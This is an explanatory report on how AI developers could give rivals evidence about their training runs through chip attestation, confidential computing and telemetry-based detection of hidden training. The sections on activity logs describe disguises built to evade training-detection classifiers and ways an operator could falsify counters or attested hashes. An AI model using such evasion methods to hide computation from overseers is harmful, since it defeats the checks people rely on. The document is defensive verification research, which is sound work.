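# Can an AI developer prove on its own that its training is benign? Hardware attestation and workload verification without reciprocity

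## What would a developer prove, and to whom?

Hardware attestation and workload verification let a computer's operator give outsiders evidence about what the computer ran. In attestation, a chip signs a report on its own hardware and software with a key its maker built in. Workload verification covers a wider set of checks on a workload, which is any job that runs on a set of chips. For example, the operator can log the chips' activity or let someone else rerun a sample of the work. Researchers who apply these methods to artificial intelligence (AI) usually have in mind an international agreement under which each side checks that the other is keeping to agreed limits. An AI developer could also volunteer such evidence to a rival that has signed no agreement and offers nothing in return.

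The developer here is the company or state project that offers evidence about its own AI work, and the rival is the competing company or state it hopes to convince. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call them the Prover and the Verifier, terms from computer security that other technical papers also use.

### How training looks from outside

A current AI model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. A very large set of numbers, called weights, determines what the network does with an input. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text, images or other data through the network and adjusts the weights step by step so that the outputs better meet a set objective. A long first round of training produces a general model, and later rounds, called fine-tuning, shape its behaviour. Inference is the use of the finished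 model to produce outputs, such as answers to users' questions, and does not change the weights.

Both activities consist of arithmetic on an enormous scale, usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing, estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that recent gains have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computing at the time of use. A rival can therefore infer less than it once could about what a system can do from the size of its first training run.

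Any of the data centres that Epoch AI tracks, the largest of which is the 1,246-megawatt Colossus 2 in Memphis, may be used for experiments, for training or for running models for customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and development and inference. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. So a rival that knew exactly how many chips OpenAI had would still not know how many of them were training a new model. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies, so either would probably need its cloud provider's help to produce evidence from the chips.

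Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a site in Inner Mongolia updated in November 2026, illustrates how much can be learned from a distance. The analysts used satellite images to infer that buildings had begun operating, based on signs that cooling fans were moving and, in one case, cars parked out front. Vapour above the cooling towers suggested that one building was still running months later. They estimate a capacity equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and name the two Huawei chip models they think the site uses, but the profile doesn't cover what those chips compute.

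*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains why a visit would add little. An inspector in a data centre can see the layout, the machines and the connections between them, but the chips are general-purpose, and a threatening computation looks the same as a harmless one. Harack and colleagues allow one exception. If developers could not spread training over several sites, and a state paid a large premium to gather an enormous number of chips in one place, a rival could reasonably guess that it was building an enormous model. They do not rely on this exception because they assume that spreading the work will be practical.

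Testing the products that a developer sells does not help much either. Baker and colleagues point out that such tests miss whatever the developer keeps private, and that a dishonest developer may recognise the tester and change what it shows.

### What "benign" covers

The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay he wrote before the US election of November 2024, gave the problem its name. To signal benignness credibly is to demonstrate that an AI system, or the organisation behind it, "is not a significant danger to third parties". He spells this out as four things of which outsiders should be highly confident:

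1. The organisation will not cause a catastrophe by accident, equip others to cause one, or guard its technology so loosely that a thief could.
2. Its account of how it assesses and reduces risks is true and leaves nothing out.
3. Its account of how people use its technology, and of the uses it restricts, is equally true and complete.
4. It has no present plan to harm others deliberately, and a change of plan would become visible early enough for others to respond.

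This is a demanding standard, and Brundage thought no testing of models before release had come close to meeting it. But his definition excludes economic harm, so a country whose industries lose ground to a competitor's AI has no complaint under it.

The four conditions combine three kinds of claims that need very different evidence. The first is about what was computed, that is, whether these weights came from this code and these data, with this many FLOP. The second is about what the resulting model can do, such as whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. The third is about what the model's owner intends. A developer could truthfully document every step of training a dangerous model. An owner with hostile plans could also have a model that passes every safety test.

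Evidence from chips bears most directly on the computation. It helps indirectly with the model's capabilities, by establishing that the model under test is the one the developer trained and uses. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could reassure adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It distinguishes a model's capabilities from its propensities, meaning whether it would use those capabilities if its operator asked. Training can make a model refuse certain requests, but anyone who holds the weights can easily undo that training. A developer that relies on refusals would therefore have to show that nobody has altered the model since.

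Intentions are even harder to prove, because they can change. Patell and Guest observe that governments replace their personnel, individuals revise their aims, and conduct under today's constraints may be a poor guide to conduct after a large gain in power. Computing evidence comes closest to showing intentions when it supports a claim about use. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, suggests that a state could show that its civilian computing resources are serving civilian purposes. A rival would then learn something about the state's present plans, but little about its plans for next year.

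### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker and colleagues offer the most useful breakdown of what a rival would have to check. In their account, an organisation first declares the large groups of chips it owns and what it ran on them, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential. The rival then has to establish that the declared work is acceptable and that no other work took place. They split each of these goals into two subgoals.

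| Subgoal | What the rival needs to establish | How a developer could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Declared models and outputs came from the declared computation | It gives a false account of a training run |
| 1B | Declared models, data and code have the required properties | It honestly declares training data that include forbidden biological sequences |
| 2A | Known data centres did no large-scale work beyond what was declared | It leaves a second training run out of its declarations |
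| 2B | No large hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips exist | It trains a model at a secret site |

"Large-scale" here means the amount of computation that thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months. Baker and colleagues chose this level to track work near the frontier without inspecting small users. A small but dangerous use of an existing model may therefore fall outside the scheme.

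A developer that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught, so a rival's overall chance of catching it is roughly the lowest of the chances for the four subgoals. If the rival would notice a violation of 1A, 1B or 2A 95% of the time, but a hidden site only 10% of the time, its overall chance is about 10%. This rule is approximate, since a developer could also spread small violations over several subgoals.

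Much of the technical work concentrates on 1A and 2A and relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change and does not reveal them. A developer can commit to a record by handing over its hash. It can then keep the record private, but cannot later swap it for another without detection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies this to a whole data centre. The rival captures, hashes and timestamps all the traffic going in and out, and the developer must later be able to show that its declared workloads account for that traffic.

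Subgoal 1A may be enough to prove a positive claim, such as "We trained this model in this way," but a negative claim, such as "We trained nothing more dangerous than this," requires all four subgoals. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof, since a state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but no single demonstration proves that it lacks one. They think the burden is eased somewhat because chips are finite. The more of a known stock the developer accounts for, the fewer chips remain for anything secret.

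The relief that gives depends on the size of the stock. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. If OpenAI accounted for nine tenths of it, the unexplained tenth would be equivalent to about 174,000 chips, more than the roughly 103,000 that Epoch AI estimates the company had in total two years earlier.

Subgoal 2B raises a further difficulty for a company, which can open its own sites but cannot vouch for its government's sites. A rival state may not care about the distinction between the company and its government. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as an extension of American state power.

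### Why a developer might act alone

One motive is to slow a race. Brundage argues that companies and armed forces cut corners on safety when they fear that others are doing so, and that they can more easily be careful when they know their competitors are. OpenAI raised the same worry in 2020, when it introduced a report on how outsiders could check developers' claims and asked whether a developer could verify that its competitors would follow best practice. On this reasoning, a developer that proves its own caution gives its rivals one less reason to rush.

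A developer can prove what it did in training without doing less of it. Baker and colleagues note that a state which alone takes precautions may weaken its own AI industry and still face the same hazards from everyone else's systems. This standard objection is a good argument against slowing down alone, but it has less force against offering evidence alone. Producing the evidence still takes engineering work and may reveal secrets.

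The other motive is to avoid attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no great power will let another build AI strong enough to dominate it, or AI that its makers might fail to control. They expect states to disable such projects, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. States could escalate from espionage to covert sabotage of training runs, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, physical strikes and finally wider hostilities.

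Under MAIM, a project is at risk if any rival *believes* that it poses an unacceptable danger, whether or not it does. A data centre that only answers customers' questions could become a target by mistake. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that states that want to keep building more capable AI have an incentive to become more transparent, since this lowers the risk of sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers the potential attacker's position and makes a related point, that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing. Harack and colleagues quote an earlier form of the argument from the strategist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that a nation close to an irresistible surprise-attack weapon "may have reason to forswear it unilaterally", if it could find a way, to forestall a desperate first strike by a rival.

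The weight this motive deserves depends on how likely such attacks are, and specialists disagree widely about that. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range and researchers who consider preventive war improbable at the low end. Their own argument does not need a high estimate, because a rival is unlikely to be certain that AI can deliver overwhelming power, that the developer will achieve it, or that the developer would abuse it. Given such doubt, even modest reassurance might keep the rival from attacking. Openness also carries a risk, because a list of data centres would show an attacker where to strike. Baker and colleagues think this risk is manageable, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

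### Acting alone and complying with an agreement

The parties to an agreement decide in advance which rules count, what each must declare, who may inspect and what follows from a violation. A developer acting alone has to settle much of this itself. It chooses what to claim and when, and it can stop whenever it likes. The rival has no right to ask further questions and no duty to look at what the developer provides. The choice of claim matters especially for subgoal 1B. Baker and colleagues caution that a model can satisfy a technical rule, such as a ceiling on training FLOP, without addressing the concern behind it. A developer that writes its own rule may choose one it can easily pass.

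The term "unilateral verification" can mislead here. Harack and colleagues use it to mean one state monitoring another without the other's cooperation, by satellite or through spies, which is nearly the opposite of a developer volunteering evidence.

In a middle case between these two, a developer releases a little information, waits to see whether its rival does the same, and then releases more. Brundage suggests this tit-for-tat exchange as a way to build trust. Some of the strongest technical methods also fall between the two cases, because they depend on equipment that both sides have examined, such as devices that intercept traffic between chips, or on a neutral data centre that both oversee. Without an agreement, a developer can invite its rival to examine the equipment, but the rival may decline.

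## How does a chip attest to a training run?

Chipmakers developed attestation for cloud customers. A company that rents computers may not want their owner to read its data or models, so it can run its work in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The industry calls this confidential computing. Attestation lets the customer check remotely that a genuine TEE is running the expected software before sending it anything secret, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights.

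A developer that wants to reassure a rival would use the same mechanism, but the developer would be both the operator of the machines and the party under suspicion, and the rival would do the checking. Hiding data from the operator no longer matters, because the data are its own. The rival wants to know that the operator could not interfere with the work or misreport it.

### From a built-in key to a signed report

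Attestation depends on digital signatures. Whoever holds a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the message since. On a chip that supports attestation, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a private signing key into the chip and certifies the matching public key. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes such a key in the company's Blackwell graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI training. The key never leaves the hardware, so neither the firmware nor the host machine can read it.
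2. As the machine starts up, each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing over control. The chip stores the result where later software cannot overwrite it.
3. The verifier sends a random number that it has not used before.
4. The chip puts the stored hashes and the random number into a report and signs it.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then compares the hashes with reference values that the software's publisher has released.

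In a common version of step 2, the chip keeps one running value and updates it with every layer. If *L*ᵢ is the *i*-th layer, *H* is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to", the new value is *m*ᵢ = *H*(*m*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *H*(*L*ᵢ)). A change to any layer changes every value after it, and no later layer can restore the original values. Many chips also have secure boot, which prevents firmware from starting if it lacks the maker's signature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 has secure boot and keys fixed in the hardware.

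The random number in step 3 prevents the developer from saving a good report, changing the software and later presenting the old report as new.

For step 5, Nvidia publishes a reference manifest for its GPUs and runs a service that does the comparison. A match shows that the chip started with firmware that Nvidia released, but not that the firmware is free of flaws. The procedure works only if the manufacturer is honest and has kept its keys safe.

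Nvidia says attestation typically happens only once, at start-up, and this further limit matters more for training. A rival that receives the report learns what state the machine was in at that point, but a training run may then go on for months.

### Joining the GPU's report to the CPU's

In a training job, the host machine's central processor (CPU) loads the program, fetches the data and sends the GPU its instructions. If the developer could alter what the CPU sends, even an accurate report from the GPU would prove little about the training run, so both chips have to be inside the protected boundary.

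On the CPU, the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine, a complete operating system with its applications that the hardware isolates from everything else on the host. Intel's version is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how TDX produces a report. An Intel software module hashes the virtual machine's contents when it starts. When the virtual machine requests a report, the CPU combines those hashes with any extra data the virtual machine supplies and adds a code that reveals tampering. A separate Intel component checks the code and signs the result, which Intel calls a quote. Anyone with Intel's certificates can verify a quote.

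The GPU starts in its own confidential mode, agrees on encryption keys with the virtual machine, and supplies its own signed evidence about its firmware and settings. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the GPU releases the session keys only after this evidence passes the check. From then on, the two chips encrypt what they send each other.

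Chantasantitam and colleagues then include the GPU's evidence in the data that the CPU signs, so one quote covers both chips. If a developer attached an ordinary GPU, the quote would lack this evidence and a verifier would notice. But joining the reports requires the rival to trust two manufacturers.

### From software to a model's history

Such a report supports the claim that particular software started on a particular machine. To make a stronger claim, such as that a model came from particular code and data, a developer can have the measured software hash its own inputs and outputs and put those hashes into the extra data that the chip signs. A rival that has examined the software and recognises its hash then knows how the signed values were produced.

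*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) was the first framework to do this for machine learning with trusted execution environments (TEEs). Mithril Security, a French start-up, had already applied a similar idea in AICert, which uses a server's separate security chip to bind a model's weights to its training code and data.

Laminator runs inside Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an older kind of TEE that protects a single application. A short program, which Duddu and colleagues call a measurer, reads the training data, a description of the model's architecture and the training settings. It then trains the model, hashes these inputs and the finished weights, and obtains a signature over the hashes. Other measurers attest to a model's accuracy on a test set, to the make-up of a data set, or to the fact that a particular output came from a particular model and input. To cover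 a new property, someone writes a new measurer and has it certified, and verifiers don't have to change their software.

Duddu and colleagues found that attestation itself added almost no time to training six small models on census records, photographs of faces and film reviews. It added at most 0.32%, in an 11-second run, and 0.01% or less in the longer runs. Signing took 15 to 31 milliseconds regardless of model size. Attesting to outputs one at a time added between 39% and 3,955%, because producing an output took so little time. Duddu and colleagues suggest having the chip attest once to an ordinary signing key and using that key to sign each output.

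These experiments show that signing takes little compute, but they don't show that anyone could train a modern model this way. Everything ran on a CPU. The largest model had 14.7 million weights, and one with only 2 million took 59 hours to train.

Laminator also depends on trusted certifiers outside the chip, because hardware can attest to a computation but not to where a data set came from or whether it is suitable. The certifiers sign their own statements about those questions. Someone also has to certify which measurer may attest to which property. In the prototype, Duddu and colleagues wrote the list of approved measurers and properties directly into the verifier's software.

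### Fingerprinting data that do not fit in memory

Laminator hashes its data while reading them into protected memory. Text collections for language models can be far too large to fit there. The Pile, a widely used one, takes up more than 800 GB. Training programs usually leave such data on disk and fetch records in random order as needed. The disk is outside the TEE, so the developer could change a record after the program hashes it but before the program uses it.

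Chantasantitam and colleagues designed PAL\*M to deal with this, and to bring in the GPU. The training program hashes each record at the moment it fetches it. An ordinary running hash would come out differently for every random order, so they use a multiset hash, which depends on the items in a collection but not on their order. Where *h*(*b*) turns an item *b* into a number and *n*(*b*) counts how often the item occurs, the fingerprint of a data set *D* is

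MSH(*D*) = ∏ *h*(*b*)^*n*(*b*)

The multiplication takes place in a finite field, a number system in which results stay within a fixed range. The order of multiplication does not affect the product, and the program needs to store only one number as it goes.

Each item is a record paired with its position in the data set. If the program requests record 17 and the disk returns record 4, the program hashes the wrong pair, and the final fingerprint does not match. This works only if the program reads every record exactly once. For jobs that use only part of a data set, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that allows a check on any single record but requires more work per record. If a verifier knows a data set only by its ordinary hash, the developer can run a separate attested job that computes both that hash and the fingerprint from the same data and signs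 them together.

The PAL\*M paper reports tests of the system on a machine with an Intel TDX processor and one H100. The training test used GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, and BookCorpus, a collection of novels. The run took a little under seven hours. Other tests covered fine-tuning and testing three newer models with about 4 to 8 billion weights. The table gives the share of total running time that PAL\*M added.

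| Attested job | Data in protected memory | Data on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 0.01% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning three larger models | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–2.3% |
| Testing them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 0.9–2.5% | 7.7–11.2% |
| Preparing a data set for training | 0.4% | 37.6% |

The pattern arises because fingerprinting a record takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds whatever the job, which is a large share of the time when a job does little else with the record. Chantasantitam and colleagues summarise the overhead for common operations as under 11%, although their results reach 11.2% for one test and 11.4% for a chat session. They compared against a machine already running in confidential mode, so these figures exclude that mode's overhead.

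This method seems able to handle the volume of data used to train a frontier model. Each GPT-2 record held 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). At the same speed, fingerprinting ten trillion tokens would take one processor core about nine months, or a thousand cores less than seven hours.

PAL\*M also suits a developer acting alone, because the verifier does not have to be present. Whoever starts the job keeps the signed quote, and any number of verifiers can check it later. Only the random challenge has to change, since no verifier is there to supply it. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest deriving it from a timestamp instead.

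A check with Tamarin, a program that searches for logical flaws in security protocols, confirmed that an attacker who controls the host's software and disk cannot forge or replay the evidence. The check assumes that the chips work as their makers describe, and it does not cover physical attacks, even though a suspected developer may have the machines in its own building.

### A worked claim

Suppose a developer announces that it trained model W with code C on data set D, and intends to keep C and D secret. It publishes the image of its confidential virtual machine, which consists of the operating system, drivers and measurer. It then trains W inside that machine and publishes the signed quote, which contains the GPU's evidence and the hashes of the image, C, D and W.

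| Part of the claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Genuine chips in confidential mode did the work | Signatures that trace back to Intel and Nvidia |
| The machine started with the published image | A signature. The rival can hash the image itself and compare |
| A program with C's hash read data with D's hash and produced weights with W's hash | A signature, provided that the published measurer works as intended |
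| C is a training program of the kind the developer describes | The developer's word |
| D contains what the developer says, from the sources it names | The developer's word, or an outside certifier's |
| Customers are using W | The developer's word, unless it also attests to inference |
| Nobody has since trained W further, or trained another model elsewhere | The developer's word |

In the third row, the developer has committed itself to one particular program, C, and one particular body of data, D, which would be useful in a future dispute or inspection. But while C and D stay secret, the rival does not know what either of them is, because a hash identifies a file only to someone who already has a copy. If D were a public data set, the rival could hash its own copy and recognise it.

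The rival cannot even be sure that the program used D to produce W. A secret program might read D, discard it and output weights it already contained, and the three hashes would still be accurate. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. If a developer attests to training a model with a certain privacy technique, the attestation confirms that the code ran but not that it implements the technique correctly.

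PAL\*M hashes the architecture, settings and data separately, so the developer could publish the training program and keep only the settings and data secret. The rival could then read how the program turns data into weights, which would remove most of the doubt about whether W came from D.

To show what D contains, the developer could publish a checking program, run it on the data inside a TEE and release the signed result with D's hash. Laminator used this method to attest to the proportions of men and women in a data set. A developer might instead screen for the forbidden biological sequences in Baker and colleagues' example. Because the training quote contains the same hash, the rival learns, without seeing the data, that the data used to train W passed the check. How much this reassures the rival depends on what the program checks for, and the rival may give the result little weight if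 the developer alone chose the program.

Later stages can be linked in the same way. A quote for fine-tuning records the hash of W as input and the hash of the new model as output, and a quote for a safety test can refer to the new model's hash. Each additional quote lets a verifier check another row of the table by signature instead of taking the developer's word for it. The last row is the exception, because a signature on one job gives no information about jobs that the developer did not attest to.

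### How large a run can the chips vouch for?

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet support work on several GPUs at once. In May, the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers to discuss verification. The workshop's report, *AViD Workshop 2026*, describes current systems as typically unsuitable for practical large-scale training and for running the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory.

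Ansari's statement was already out of date when it was published. It relies on an earlier paper by Petrie and colleagues, who noted that Nvidia had suggested adding multi-GPU support in its next generation of chips. By the time Ansari's statement appeared, even the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, had a form of this support. Nvidia had released a mode that places eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches between them in one confidential virtual machine, with attestation for both the GPUs and the switches. However, the GPUs do not encrypt the data they send one another in this mode. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) adds that the H100's main memory is not encrypted either.

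The Blackwell generation added encryption on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Nvidia lists machines with up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs as supporting confidential computing with this encryption. The feature came some time after the chips. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer could not get it to work, was told it would come in a later driver, and eventually confirmed that eight-GPU systems were running.

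Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured how much confidential mode slows training. They trained two models of about 41 and 43 billion weights on eight B200s, with the mode on and off. Training took 11% to 13% longer with it on. When they switched the 41-billion-weight model to a less precise number format, the slowdown rose to 24%. They attribute the whole slowdown to encrypting the traffic between GPUs, since the arithmetic ran at full speed. They did not test whether the protection works or measure how long attestation takes. A developer could afford a slowdown of this size, but on a project costing hundreds of millions of dollars it would be a large expense for evidence that a rival may ignore.

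Eight GPUs are still far too few to train a model like Grok 4. In confidential mode, each B200 in that test performed about 550 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, one eight-GPU machine would need about 3,600 years to do the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 13,000 such machines, even if connecting them didn't slow them down.

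Blackwell systems fall short when machines must be connected to each other. For work on several GPUs, Nvidia's *Release Notes* require all the GPUs in a machine to belong to a single confidential virtual machine, and the supported set-up provides no way to extend that virtual machine to a second host. GPUs in a large cluster normally exchange data directly through their network cards. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this route, so data must pass through the CPU at each end. They measured that path at about 10 GB per second, compared with the 1,800 GB per second that Nvidia gives for NVLink inside the machine. They did not measure training across machines, so their results do not show how much a full cluster would slow down. Still, the workshop's judgement about large-scale training looks right for Blackwell.

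Many of the largest current installations have a different problem, because their racks join 72 Blackwell GPUs to Nvidia's own Grace CPUs. A confidential GPU needs a host CPU with a TEE, and Nvidia's comparison of CPUs marks confidential computing as not available for Grace. Supermicro, which makes these racks, seems to disagree, since the title of its *Secure AI* names the 72-GPU model alongside Nvidia Confidential Computing. Nvidia's comparison is the better guide because Nvidia designed the CPU. A developer with a data centre full of these racks may therefore need new hardware to produce the evidence.

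Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, is meant to remove that obstacle. Its Vera CPU has a TEE, and Nvidia describes a single protected environment that covers all of a rack's 72 GPUs, its CPUs and the links between them. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin as a supported platform.

| Generation | Largest protected unit | Traffic between its GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 GPUs | Not encrypted in the 8-GPU mode |
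| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin | 72 GPUs, as described by Nvidia | Encrypted |

A Rubin rack holds about 20 terabytes of GPU memory, with up to 288 GB on each GPU, so a model with several terabytes of weights would fit inside one protected unit. If the system works as Nvidia describes, the workshop's objection to running very large models no longer applies. Rubin also supports a standard for bringing devices such as network cards inside the protected boundary. Asad and Grunseid expect this standard to restore direct transfers between machines where both the GPU and the network card support it. That could make confidential training across many racks practical, but this is less certain because Nvidia's description includes no measurements of such a run.

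Even with faster connections, the developer would have many separate reports to combine. At every step of a distributed run, each machine adjusts its copy of the weights using results from the others, so one altered machine could affect the whole model. A verifier would have to establish that every machine was genuine and that they exchanged data only with one another. PAL\*M's fingerprints help with part of this, because multiplying the fingerprints from all the machines gives the fingerprint of the whole data set. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave the rest to future work, including what to do about corrupted machines and how complicated verification would become.

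A developer with one Blackwell machine can already attest to smaller jobs, such as fine-tuning or testing a model that fits on eight GPUs, or show which model is answering users' requests. *AViD Workshop 2026* singles out the last of these as feasible with current methods and commercially useful, since it would also alert a company to tampering with its own model. This check would not show a rival how the developer trained the model.

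## Can activity logs show whether chips were training a model?

Logs of every chip's moment-to-moment activity would also cover jobs for which the developer produced no signed report. They rely on telemetry, which measures things like a chip's power draw and memory use without showing the data it processes. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing and fraud detection. A rival could use such logs to work out whether the chips were training a model and how much total computation they did.

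### Why training leaves a different trace

Inference needs only a forward pass, from input to output. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and then a weight update. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that a backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. Training on a page of text therefore takes about three times as much computation and energy as a forward pass on the same page.

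That ratio isn't enough to show whether the chip was training a model, because the log doesn't record how many pages the chip processed, and a chip can work just as hard on inference. Rahman and Tajdari compared arithmetic with memory traffic in 286 inference set-ups on an H100, and 101 fell within the range for training. A detector therefore has to track how the readings change over time.

Training produces a recognisable pattern in a chip's memory use and power draw. The chip must keep intermediate results for the backward pass, so memory use climbs at the start of a run and then levels off. The weight update is limited more by memory speed than by arithmetic speed, so the chip briefly draws less current at every step. This dip was the clearest sign of training in the tests on a single GPU reported in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and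 Kulp, 2026).

When many chips train one model together, they have to exchange results at each step, and their power draw falls while they do. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes the effect at a large site as a pulse in total power draw about once a second. Inference usually produces fluctuations without a steady pulse, because customers' requests start and finish at different times.

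None of these readings contains any text, code or weights. The same program would produce much the same readings whether it trained on novels or on laboratory protocols. A developer with trade secrets can therefore share such logs fairly comfortably, but for the same reason the logs are little help in judging whether the model is dangerous.

### Nine signals, read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari tested how well a program could recognise training from readings that Nvidia's GPUs already supply to software. They used nine signals: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, processor and memory clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host machine. Reading these once a second does not measurably slow the chip.

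The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They disguised 421 of the training runs. They cut the records into 30-second windows and described each window by 166 statistics, from which they built a random forest of 400 decision trees that vote on whether a window shows training.

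On runs left out of its training data, this classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It identified 98.9% of training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. When Rahman and Tajdari left out all the data from one GPU model and tested the classifier on that model, it was right at least 99.4% of the time on undisguised work.

The 98.2% figure covers kinds of disguise that the classifier had been trained on. Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguise over five rounds and retrained the classifier after each round. To test how it would perform against a new kind of disguise, they removed one family at a time from its training data and tested it on that family.

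| Disguises the classifier had not met | Average detection, lowest to highest family |
|---|---|
| 4 families that used several GPUs | 99.6–100% |
| 14 families that used one GPU, designed without inside knowledge of the classifier | 59–100% |
| 2 families designed with knowledge of how the classifier worked | 43–87% |

The average over all 20 was 92.2%. After training on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected that disguise every time. A rival therefore has a good reason to keep old logs and run a better classifier over them later. A developer that disguises a run today cannot know what that later classifier will detect.

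Every experiment behind these results ran on a single machine with at most eight GPUs, whereas a frontier training run needs many thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to remain distinctive because the chips have to communicate so much, but they have not tested this. They also used only Nvidia chips, so the figures do not apply to Google's or Huawei's.

The most important condition for a rival is that the operator cannot falsify the counters. Software under the operator's control normally reads them and could report any numbers. Rahman and Tajdari would require a way of reading the counters that the operator cannot tamper with, a signed channel to carry the readings, and attestation of the monitoring program. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) say in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that neither tamper-resistant ways of reading the counters nor attested monitoring firmware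 exists yet.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) considers what a verifier could measure if it trusted neither the GPU nor the host machine. The verifier could give the chip small puzzles and time the answers, since delays may show that the chip is doing other work. These delays are a much cruder signal than the nine counters.

### How many alarms would be false?

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 jobs, 10 of which are training, and the classifier gives one verdict on each. With 98.9% recall, it flags about 10 training jobs (10 × 0.989). With a false-positive rate of 3.06%, it also flags about 30 of the other jobs (990 × 0.0306). The rival receives about 40 alarms, of which about one in four is correct.

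In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 97.4% of the alarms were correct, because more than 60% of the runs were training. The same classifier's alarms would be correct much less often where training is rare, as it would be in a data centre that a developer has set aside for serving customers. Under an agreement, inspectors could follow up the 30 false alarms. A developer acting alone would have to volunteer more information about those jobs or leave the rival unsure whether they were training.

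The example is also simplified, because the published rates apply to 30-second windows. A day-long job contains 2,880 of them, and at a false-positive rate of 3.06%, about 88 would be flagged even if the job involved no training. A practical system would have to wait for many flagged windows before raising an alarm. This would prevent false alarms from scattered errors, but not from an unusual inference job that resembles training from start to finish.

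### Measurements from outside the chip

A rival that does not trust the counters could instead measure the chip's physical side effects, called side channels. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and measured the current about ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier correctly sorted 97% of these into training, inference and other work, including for models it had not been trained on.

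Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise. When a disguise was new to it, the classifier detected three of the kinds at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects the dip during weight updates raised detection of the fourth kind to at least 98%. On the four models with reported training speeds, the disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

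These figures are about as good as those for the built-in counters, though the two tests used different workloads. (Rahman and Tajdari's average for unfamiliar disguises is 92.2%, not the 98.2% that Gargiulo and Kulp quote.) The probe's advantage is that its readings reach the rival without passing through the developer's chips or software, but the rival needs physical access and probably a permanent presence on the site. The developer also loses some privacy, because fast physical measurements can reveal more than slow counters do. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered a network's architecture and weights from such measurements.

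Their test was easier in one respect than a test on a real service would be, because the inference recordings include reading prompts but not generating answers, which is a large part of what a chatbot's chips do.

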